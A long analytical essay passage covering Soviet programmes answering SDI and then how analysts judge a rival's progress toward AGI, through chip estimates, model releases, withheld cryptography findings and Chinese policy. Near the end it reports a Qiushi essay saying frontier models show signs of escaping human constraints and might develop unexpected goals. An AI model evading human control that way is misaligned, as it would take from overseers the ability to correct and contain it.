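| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | 1976 | Work stopped by September 1987 |
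| Kaskad | Attack satellites with interceptors in orbit | 1976 | Still on the books in 1990 |
| Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from silos | 1985 | One suborbital flight test, in November 1990 |
| Kamin | Place mines in space | 1985 | Still on the books in 1990 |

SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet satellite and launcher project then under way, including the Mir space station, the Energiya rocket and ordinary communications satellites. Podvig thinks the ministry probably added them to secure their funding. The package therefore looked like a Soviet programme on the scale of SDI, although much of it would have existed without Reagan's speech. Most of the new projects were paper studies.

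The Soviet Union did copy some American weapons quickly. On 13 November 1984 the United States tested, for the second time, a rocket that a fighter aircraft could fire at satellites. Two weeks later Soviet leaders approved Kontakt, a similar rocket for the MiG-31. The American rocket was not part of SDI, and because it had already flown, Soviet planners did not have to guess what the Americans were building.

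### The word "laboratory" at Reykjavik

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons on the firm condition that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years. The two leaders told each other they would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but Reagan insisted on his right to research, testing and development under the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev replied, "It's laboratory or goodbye." Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, counted Gorbachev making the demand twenty times on the last afternoon alone.

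Yonas thinks Reagan could have accepted the laboratory limit without giving up much. SDI had years of laboratory work ahead of it, and the two governments could have argued at length about what counted as a laboratory. Shultz had recommended something similar before the summit, advising Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had won the overcoat. Conservatives told Reagan that Congress would not pay for a programme under such limits. Yonas believes the opposite because, in his experience with nuclear testing agreements, legislators tend to fund research as insurance against cheating.

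Gorbachev's reasons are harder to establish. Yonas suggests that he was thinking of his own arms industry, which was preparing to launch a test craft for the Skif laser, and that a ban on work outside the laboratory would have stopped it, though the launch was still seven months away. In the papers they gave him, Gorbachev's advisers offered a different motive, which was to delay the Americans "to gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country". The advisers may have wanted to catch up while Gorbachev wanted to stop both programmes, and the same demand would have served both purposes.

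In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan said the Soviets had tied every nuclear issue into a single package focused on "killing" SDI. In *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President's Assistant*, Robert Gates, the acting CIA director, forwarded an assessment that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to give up all its ballistic missiles. They carried more than 90 percent of its intercontinental nuclear weapons, and a whole branch of its armed forces existed only to operate them. It is therefore doubtful that Reykjavik came as close to abolishing nuclear weapons as the conversation there suggests.

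Gorbachev softened his position within three weeks of the summit. Politburo notes of 30 October show that he had largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By then the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and force out some of his closest aides.

### The failed launch of Skif-DM

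Yonas thinks Gorbachev had a test craft called Skif-DM on his mind. Skif's engineers had no laser suitable for a weapon, so in 1984 they planned a demonstration craft carrying a laser of about one megawatt developed for an aircraft. In July 1985 Soviet leaders ordered a launch as early as 1986, even if the craft was only a mock-up. Podvig explains that the industry wanted to use Skif-DM and Energiya to prove it could build large space systems, and so justify the rest of the package.

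By the autumn of 1986 the engineers had nearly finished a craft 37 metres long. It had a radar, a low-power laser for tracking and a set of targets to release in orbit. It was also meant to test an exhaust designed to vent gas without producing thrust, because the hot gas from a gas-dynamic laser would otherwise push a spacecraft off its aim.

After Reykjavik this equipment became an embarrassment, because Gorbachev was demanding that the United States keep such tests out of space. In February 1987 the launch commission cancelled the experiments with the targets and the exhaust. According to Yonas, when Gorbachev visited the launch site in May, he first told the crew that there would be no launch and lectured them on the evils of weapons in space. Baklanov, the head of the space industry, briefed him that evening on the rocket's technical achievements, and Gorbachev approved the launch the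 next day.

Energiya lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but an error in Skif-DM's guidance software sent the craft into the Pacific. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a serious diplomatic setback. American officials could reasonably have taken a successful flight as proof of a Soviet laser weapon, although the craft carried no laser able to damage a satellite. By September all work on the next version had stopped.

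The ground-based projects also lost support in 1987. The Soviet military had drawn up requirements for missile defence that engineers could not meet, and new studies gave A-135 and its successors a much smaller role than the optimistic forecasts of 1985 had. Soviet officials had learned from their own programme how hard missile defence was, which gave them more reason to doubt the American programme.

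### How to defeat a shield without building one

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence. The response was asymmetric, relying on cheaper weapons and modifications instead of a Soviet shield. The industry's plans went to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. They included a programme to make Soviet missiles harder to stop, called Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), and one to develop weapons to attack SDI's satellites, called Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R").

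Soviet scientists had already suggested several of the proposals, including faster-burning engines and spinning missiles. Engineers would also protect the missile's body with heat-absorbing material.

Spinning a missile makes a laser take longer to destroy it. The 20-megawatt laser in the American debate of 1987 would make a spot 66 centimetres wide at 1,000 kilometres and destroy an unshielded missile that wasn't spinning in 0.2 seconds. A missile three metres wide is about 9.4 metres around. If it turns once a second, any strip of its skin is under the spot for only 0.66 / 9.4, or 7 percent of the time. The laser therefore needs about 0.2 / 0.07, or nearly three seconds, and longer if the skin cools between passes.

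Designers also studied a "modular" missile with several second stages. An ordinary missile is a single target until its engines stop and it releases its warheads, but the modular version would split much earlier, while still under power. A modular version of the R-36M2, the heaviest Soviet missile, would carry eight second stages, so 100 missiles would become 800 targets. Its designers calculated that it would carry almost the same load as the ordinary version and be much more likely to get through. They had a stake in that result, and nobody flew such a missile, but the increase in targets does not depend on their calculations.

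Other measures would work after the engines had stopped. In the vacuum of space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender has to tell them apart or shoot at both. Engineers also proposed manoeuvrable warheads, and gliders that would travel mostly through the atmosphere, below the reach of defences designed to work in space.

The anti-satellite weapons had a clearer weakness. Soviet planners discussed putting as many as 100 Naryad-V interceptors in silos, or four for each of the 25 laser stations that Pentagon evaluators had once proposed. But an interceptor would have needed between 30 minutes and seven hours to reach its target, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack the satellites well before launching its missiles, which would have warned the United States.

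Podvig (2013) reports a Soviet estimate that countermeasures would cost no more than five percent as much as a Soviet version of SDI. But in his later study of the same archive, Podvig applies the five percent to Kontseptsiya-R alone, compared with D-20, and puts Kontseptsiya-R at less than one percent of the cost of SK-1000. Neither comparison includes the cost of modifying the missiles. SK-1000 also included most of the Soviet space programme, which makes Kontseptsiya-R look cheap by comparison. Podvig warns that Soviet cost estimates are very unreliable. Still, most of the countermeasures used proven technology, and making a missile spin was plainly a smaller project than building a fleet of lasers.

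### Why the countermeasures made it easier to negotiate

Before 1987 Soviet arms officials had argued that the Soviet Union could not safely reduce its missiles while SDI continued, because a smaller force would be easier for a shield to stop and the Americans might build the shield after the cuts. A Soviet planning paper of January 1987 addressed this danger. It considered four possible futures, including one in which both countries halved their forces and the United States then withdrew from every treaty.

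Soviet leaders could benefit from the countermeasures without installing them. The Soviet Union was due to replace its missiles in the mid-1990s, before Velikhov's panel expected even prototype beam weapons, so engineers could add fast engines or extra stages to the next generation if the Americans went ahead. None of the Protivodeystviye measures entered service, because Soviet planners meant them for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

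Gorbachev separated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles from SDI at the end of February 1987. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls this "untying the package" and the first of several large concessions. Gorbachev later also agreed to destroy a new short-range missile, the Oka. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December. While there, he told Reagan that SDI would waste money and fail, but that the Americans could deploy it if they wished.

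Podvig's explanation, that countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to drop the link, fits the Washington summit in December better than Gorbachev's decision to untie the package in February. The leadership approved the countermeasure programmes about five months after the February decision, so the approval cannot have caused it. Earlier studies may have, since some of the core projects dated from 1984 and the planning paper was already a month old. By December, Soviet leaders had the full plans.

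Others credit Gorbachev's change of policy to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. In February 1987, at a forum in Moscow that Gorbachev attended, Sakharov said that SDI would not work and that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on it. Gorbachev changed his policy later that month.

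Sakharov had great moral authority and said in public what few Soviet officials would. But he had been out of weapons work since 1968, and the government had been studying how to defeat SDI for months before he spoke. Although he may have made the change easier to defend, there is little sign that he was the reason for it.

The change also covered only one treaty. Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until September 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the link at a meeting in Wyoming without the approval of the officials who normally set Soviet arms control positions. By then the United States had scaled back SDI and was moving from beams to small interceptors, so Soviet leaders also had less to fear.

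### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

In *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) takes the view that SDI helped end the Cold War but mattered less than other causes. He also describes two competing views, that SDI was a main cause and that it prolonged the conflict.

Those who credit SDI argue that it faced the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". The best evidence for this view comes from Gorbachev, who warned before leaving for Reykjavik, as Yonas recounts, that the country could be drawn into an arms race beyond its strength and would lose because it was already doing all it could.

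That remark is hard to reconcile with Podvig's (2013) claim that the cost of the arms race was very low on the leadership's list of concerns at the time of Reykjavik. But his evidence on Soviet spending is strong. Few of the projects in the 1985 package were new, and most of the new ones never got beyond paper. Officials did not seriously discuss moving military money to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI. In an earlier version of his study, Podvig quotes Garthoff's verdict that SDI "never got off the ground" as a way of straining the Soviet economy.

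Low Soviet spending in response to SDI rules out the simpler claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. It does not refute Gaddis, because a government can fear an expense before paying any of it. But fear of the expense explains Gorbachev's effort to stop SDI better than it explains his decision to drop his demand for limits on it. If he had still believed that he had to match the American programme, he would have had more reason to keep insisting on those limits.

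Podvig argues that SDI delayed disarmament because Soviet officials would not discuss cuts without limits on defences, and because the programme strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted more weapons. The clearest example is the intermediate-range treaty, which Gorbachev held back for four and a half months after the Reykjavik summit because of SDI. Yonas believes the summit could have led to the abolition of nuclear weapons. If so, the loss would have been far greater, but Gates's paper gives good reason to doubt it.

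Soviet scientists gave SDI even less weight. Velikhov called the idea that it had brought down the Soviet Union "a kind of a historic injustice", and Roald Sagdeev called it "nonsense". Both had told their government that SDI would fail, so they were also defending their own advice.

Lazzari concludes that even without SDI, Gorbachev would most likely have tried to end the Cold War. Gorbachev had a failing economy to repair and had already rejected the doctrine that conflict with capitalist countries was inevitable. Lazzari still thinks SDI gave him one more incentive to negotiate. This conclusion depends partly on treating the 1987 treaty as the end of the Cold War. Missile defence played a much smaller part in the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Soviet collapse, which could also be chosen as the end.

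The archive shows that Soviet designers used the prospect of an American shield to argue for new missiles. Some of SDI's supporters had predicted that uncertainty about the shield would discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles.

### The weapons that outlived SDI

The design bureau NPO Mashinostroyeniya had no intercontinental missile under development in the mid-1980s. It proposed Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead meant to get through a shield that the United States was planning but never built, and won approval in February 1987. Podvig recounts that the government cancelled the missile in September 1989 but let the bureau keep the glider, which flew twice in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to the missile defence that the United States was then deploying. The project became known as 4202, and Russia put the resulting weapon,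 Avangard, into service in December 2019.

The Albatros missile project led, through a different design, to the Topol-M, which has been in Russian silos since 1997. The upper stage of the Naryad-V anti-satellite weapon became a civilian space booster.

Russia and China objected to Golden Dome before the United States had built any of it. In a joint statement of 8 May 2025, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping called the plan deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons, on which the ABM Treaty was based. Later that month China's foreign ministry urged Washington to abandon the system. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States and suggesting that it would make new arms talks necessary.

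In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The weapons most likely to be described as answers to Golden Dome predate it, as many of the Soviet projects of 1985 predated SDI. Russia announced a long flight by its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in October 2025, but Putin had unveiled the missile in 2018 as a way around American defences. China's fields of new missile silos were visible in commercial satellite photographs by 2021, nearly four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome.

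## Estimating how close a rival is to AGI: what can be observed

Anyone with enough hardware can download a leading Chinese AI model and test it, whereas no outsider ever saw a Soviet particle beam destroy a warhead. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with its weights, the numbers set in training that are needed to run it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu have also released the weights of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret but sell access to many of them, so customers can test those models. Hundreds of millions of people already use such systems. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users.

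Analysts of beam weapons had to ask whether a programme existed, whether the weapon could work and when it would be ready. The first two questions are easier to answer for AI, because both countries have large programmes and their models already do useful work. Whether those models are close to AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

The definition of AGI also affects the predicted date. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains forecasts more than a decade apart. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, set the term AGI aside and predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI, meaning a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields, was 15 to 30 years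 away, so 2040 at the earliest. Two analysts who define AGI differently could agree on everything Chinese models can do today and still give very different dates for Chinese AGI.

### Counting chips from space

Advanced AI needs many chips, and almost all the electricity they use becomes heat. Data centres therefore have large outdoor cooling units that satellites can photograph. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used those units to estimate the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, and is one of the country's largest AI sites.

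Researchers at Epoch AI measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Apparent water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs over moving fans suggested that the site was running, though one of the four buildings showed no such signs.

Photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that researchers use as a standard for comparison. The 910Cs are therefore equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000.

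Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This estimate is rough. The researchers' 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

Buildings are a poor guide to computing capacity unless their cooling units are counted too. One zone of the Horinger campus has nearly identical three-storey buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. A small building can also hold a lot of computing power. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 AI processors in a hall of about 2,000 square metres. The reactor building that Keegan took for a beam weapon was more than six times as large.

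Forecasts for a site are more open to alarmist readings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, which a worst-case analyst would use as the starting point.

National totals are less certain than the figures for one site. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count puts China at more than 24 gigawatts and the United States at 56, so China has about 43 percent as much. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. The first comparison includes data centres full of ordinary servers, while the second leaves out China's other chips and counts Nvidia's sales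 to the whole world. Someone could make China look close behind or far behind by choosing which comparison to quote.

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which photographs of China would not show. The rented chips are equivalent to about a million H100s, according to ServerNews' *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. That is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The same report forecast that the total would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but a month later the United States moved to block such rentals, according to the technology commentator Parekh in *AI* (2026).

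American policy could also push the figure the other way. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Forecasting Chinese computing power therefore depends partly on predicting American decisions.

Smuggling is hard to observe, but analysts can sometimes show that even a large amount would leave a rival far behind. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Huawei struggles to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Such a limit is useful because it holds even if analysts have missed a great deal of smuggling.

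### Released models, test scores and published research

A released model is better evidence than a data centre because it shows what a company has done with its chips. The visitors to Sary Shagan in 1989 had to rely on their hosts' word for the power of the lasers, but someone who downloads a model can choose the tests. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, by the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), argues from test results that China's gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and first on some coding tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software weaknesses.

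These results show that Chinese companies build very good models, but they don't measure the gap well. A model in fourth place could be slightly or far behind the one in first. Kimi K3's position also changed with the test, so an analyst can make China look level or behind by choosing which result to report. Companies can prepare a model for the kinds of task in a well-known test, and it may then do worse on unfamiliar work.

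A high score also doesn't show that a company could have reached it alone. According to Parekh, Chinese companies got close to American ones by using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips and by training their models on the answers of American models. If he is right, a Chinese company can have a model nearly as good as an American one but would struggle to go further without American chips and models.

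People often express the gap in months by comparing when each side released models of similar ability, but release dates can mislead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in November and releases it at once. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese company is ten months behind. If the Chinese company had held its model back instead, comparing release dates would exaggerate the American lead.

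Published research can reveal methods as well as results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used an AI model to find two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

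Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code could try it. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify a result like that, but an expert still has to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

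But companies choose what to publish, and some of their claims are much harder to check. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible, along with a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses Huawei's hardware in detail. Detail makes a leak easier to test but doesn't make it true, as Keegan's detailed account of Semipalatinsk showed.

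### Unreleased models and the cryptography announcement

Publicly available models show only the minimum a company can do, since its strongest abilities may be unavailable to outsiders and some models are used only inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

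On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

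The announcement shows that the models can do this kind of work. Two companies did it independently, and both are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They probably wouldn't go to that expense over a trivial discovery. But a foreign analyst can't tell how serious the weaknesses are, how much people helped the models, or whether the same methods would work on other problems.

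The missing dates also make it harder to estimate how far the companies' secret models are ahead of their public ones. If the companies found the weaknesses in November, the gap may be small. If they found them in the summer, the models they used are already months old, and they may now have better ones.

Official warnings did little to narrow the possibilities. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, in a statement with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a weakness can endanger important secrets without endangering everyone at once. But an analyst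 in Beijing who read only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was. Even investors in the United States were unsure what to believe, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Anthropic published the July attacks, which did not affect any system in use. The companies withheld the December attacks because those do affect systems in use. Withholding them was responsible, but it means published research may understate progress, especially in the areas that matter most. Despite this secrecy, rivals now know that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, much as Soviet scientists knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb could work.

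Better algorithms are harder still to observe, because they can improve a model without any new chips. A simple way to express this is

E = C × A,

where E is effective computing power, C is the raw power of the chips and A is how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose better methods triple A every year, which is an invented figure. A company with a fourteenth of its rival's chips could then match the rival's present position in about 2.4 years, since 3^2.4 is about 14, and satellites would record no change at its data centre.

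The rival would meanwhile be improving its own methods and could copy anything published, so only a secret advantage in A would close the gap. A company with more chips can also try more ideas, which probably helps it find better methods first. Still, an estimate based on chips alone can miss a surprise. According to *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one lesson of DeepSeek's sudden prominence was that the United States and its allies "lack a reliable system" for tracking Chinese AI.

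### Whether China's government is racing to AGI

Some Chinese companies clearly want AGI, though the government's aims are much less clear. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek also aims for AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

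The most direct official evidence is one clause in China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, translates it as a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The clause is significant for that reason, but it takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, and "explore" suggests less urgency than I would expect from a country racing to build AGI.

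The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, according to a newsletter copied on Personal Learnings. Beijing's city government seemed to use it in the weaker sense in 2023. But the newsletter quotes a Chinese definition that equates the term with "strong AI", which can apply its knowledge to new tasks as a person would.

Those who believe the government is racing look beyond that clause. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies turn breakthroughs into products. On this view, the government can pursue AGI and spread AI through the economy at the same time. CSET goes further and counts AGI as a goal of the national government.

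The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues instead that Beijing cares more about long-term development and that the race is mainly an American idea. The government's "AI Plus" action plan of August 2025 also suggests that adoption is the priority. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* cites the action plan's targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it treats these as signals to officials and companies, not firm goals. Both the article and the action plan predate the Five-Year Plan, so neither can show whether that plan's clause on AGI marked a change.

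Both camps cite some of the same people. The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's remarks and DeepSeek's success as evidence of what the party-state believes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. Neither man speaks for the government, so their ambitions are weak evidence about its plans either way.

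Chinese party journals are closer to official thinking, but they don't all agree. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei (2026), in *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, described AI as a new "production tool" without a mind of its own and warned that misunderstanding AI could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang admitted that China still depended on others for advanced training chips, and wanted it to find a path that relied less on adding computing power.

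Five months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, took a very different tone. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026).

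According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It is good evidence that influential people in China take very powerful AI seriously, but weak evidence of a race, because someone who fears an intelligence explosion might want to build such AI first, slow everyone down or negotiate. Qing Yuan asked for AI to stay under human control and for countries to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, but did not call for a slowdown. The essay also blamed unnamed countries for export controls, so it had a diplomatic purpose as well.

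Spending is also inconclusive, because a government that wants AI in every factory needs many of the same chips, engineers and power stations as one that wants AGI. The open release of Chinese models fits the first aim somewhat better, since a government that expected a decisive lead from its best AI would have reason to stop companies giving it away. But the Chinese government may be tolerating open release only while its companies are behind. On present evidence, the government supports companies pursuing AGI, but nothing it has published shows a national crash programme to build AGI first.

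Chinese observers have the same difficulty with the United States. The Wire China reported that prominent American think tanks and commissions have called for an AGI "Manhattan Project", but that in 2025 the Trump administration seemed more sceptical of AGI and more interested in selling American technology abroad. Zhou saw a deep contradiction in how Washington wanted to control AI, because the treasury secretary was discussing government stakes in leading AI companies while the Pentagon had labelled one of them, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. An analyst who assumed the worst could read the same facts as evidence that the government was taking charge of its AI companies for a race.

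### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. Building on Jervis's security dilemma, she expects states that can't judge each other's AI to assume the worst. She thinks a longer period before AGI brings a greater risk of miscalculation, and compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than approaching it slowly, if the main governments can follow each other's progress.

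She also expects AGI itself to help. For example, it could simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, making leaders less likely to misread each other. She assumes only partial openness, with governments able to observe such things as test results and the scale of training, perhaps through hardware audits and energy records. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that leaders may trust a flawed simulation too much.

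Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He writes that companies once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. He adds that developers know how to make AI more capable but not how to understand or control it reliably. If so, a government could still face a serious accident even if it knew exactly how far its rival had got.

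His timeline creates another problem for her argument. Moving faster could remove many years of uncertainty if AGI is 20 years away, but at most about a year if it arrives by the end of 2027.

The strongest reply, though, is that Kreps's argument depends mostly on transparency, and racing makes transparency less likely. In the Cold War, for example, American fears of a missile gap faded because satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites, not because either country built missiles faster.

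A faster race would end sooner, but until then it could leave each government knowing less about where the other stood. Suppose an analyst's information about a rival is always six months old. If the rival's capability, on some scale, doubles every year, it is now about 1.4 times what the analyst last saw. If it doubles every three months, it is now four times what the analyst last saw.

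## Whether a lead in AGI would be decisive, and what the belief alone can cause

Out-of-date information about a rival would be most dangerous if the rival could soon gain a weapon that nobody could counter. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee in March that AGI might suddenly provide such a "wonder weapon". He was drawing on a paper he had written the month before with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI lab whose next model could do the work of a million top programmers. A country with that model might find and exploit so many weaknesses in a rival's computers that the rival could not retaliate with a cyberattack.

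Mitre said only that this might happen. He added that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more in military innovation than inventing it first. AGI could therefore shift the balance of power without producing a single decisive weapon.

Others made stronger claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr quotes the passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

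In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what it would take for the first superintelligence to be decisive. Its owner's military power would have to leap ahead so fast that rivals could neither catch up nor interfere, and the owner would have to be able to escape nuclear retaliation.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the second condition. He argues that nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome a well-armed nuclear state, a country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of that state's weapons in one attack or stop nearly all those it launched.

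A disarming attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If 1,000 independent steps must all succeed and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the attack has only a 37 percent chance of complete success. To reach 99 percent, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Spare missiles would help, but the attacker would still have no real tests for estimating the odds.

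The defender could also make the attack harder. Decoys would multiply the targets, and a general could choose between plans by tossing a coin. No AI could predict the result without detailed information about the toss. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim. A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as hiding it in a drug shipment or releasing it from an underwater drone near a port.

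Fearon also objects to threats with no stated limits. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone suggests that AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, he replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The next suggestion might be that AGI could brainwash the officers who run the system. Fearon has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

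Fearon next imagines AGI perfecting the Star Wars shield that Reagan wanted. A rival could still smuggle in bombs, so the advocate supposes that AGI could also catch every smuggler. Fearon replies that if AGI could do anything that physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He argues that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere.

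This is a good objection to an argument that credits AGI with a new power whenever someone rebuts the last claim, but it does not show that AGI's real powers would be modest. Fearon therefore has to rely on specific limits to those powers, some firmer than others.

### Fearon's argument after the progress of 2026

Fearon proposed protecting launch orders with strong encryption combined with random codes printed on paper. After Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptography findings, announced in December 2026, a government can no longer assume that a cipher is safe just because human experts have failed to break it.

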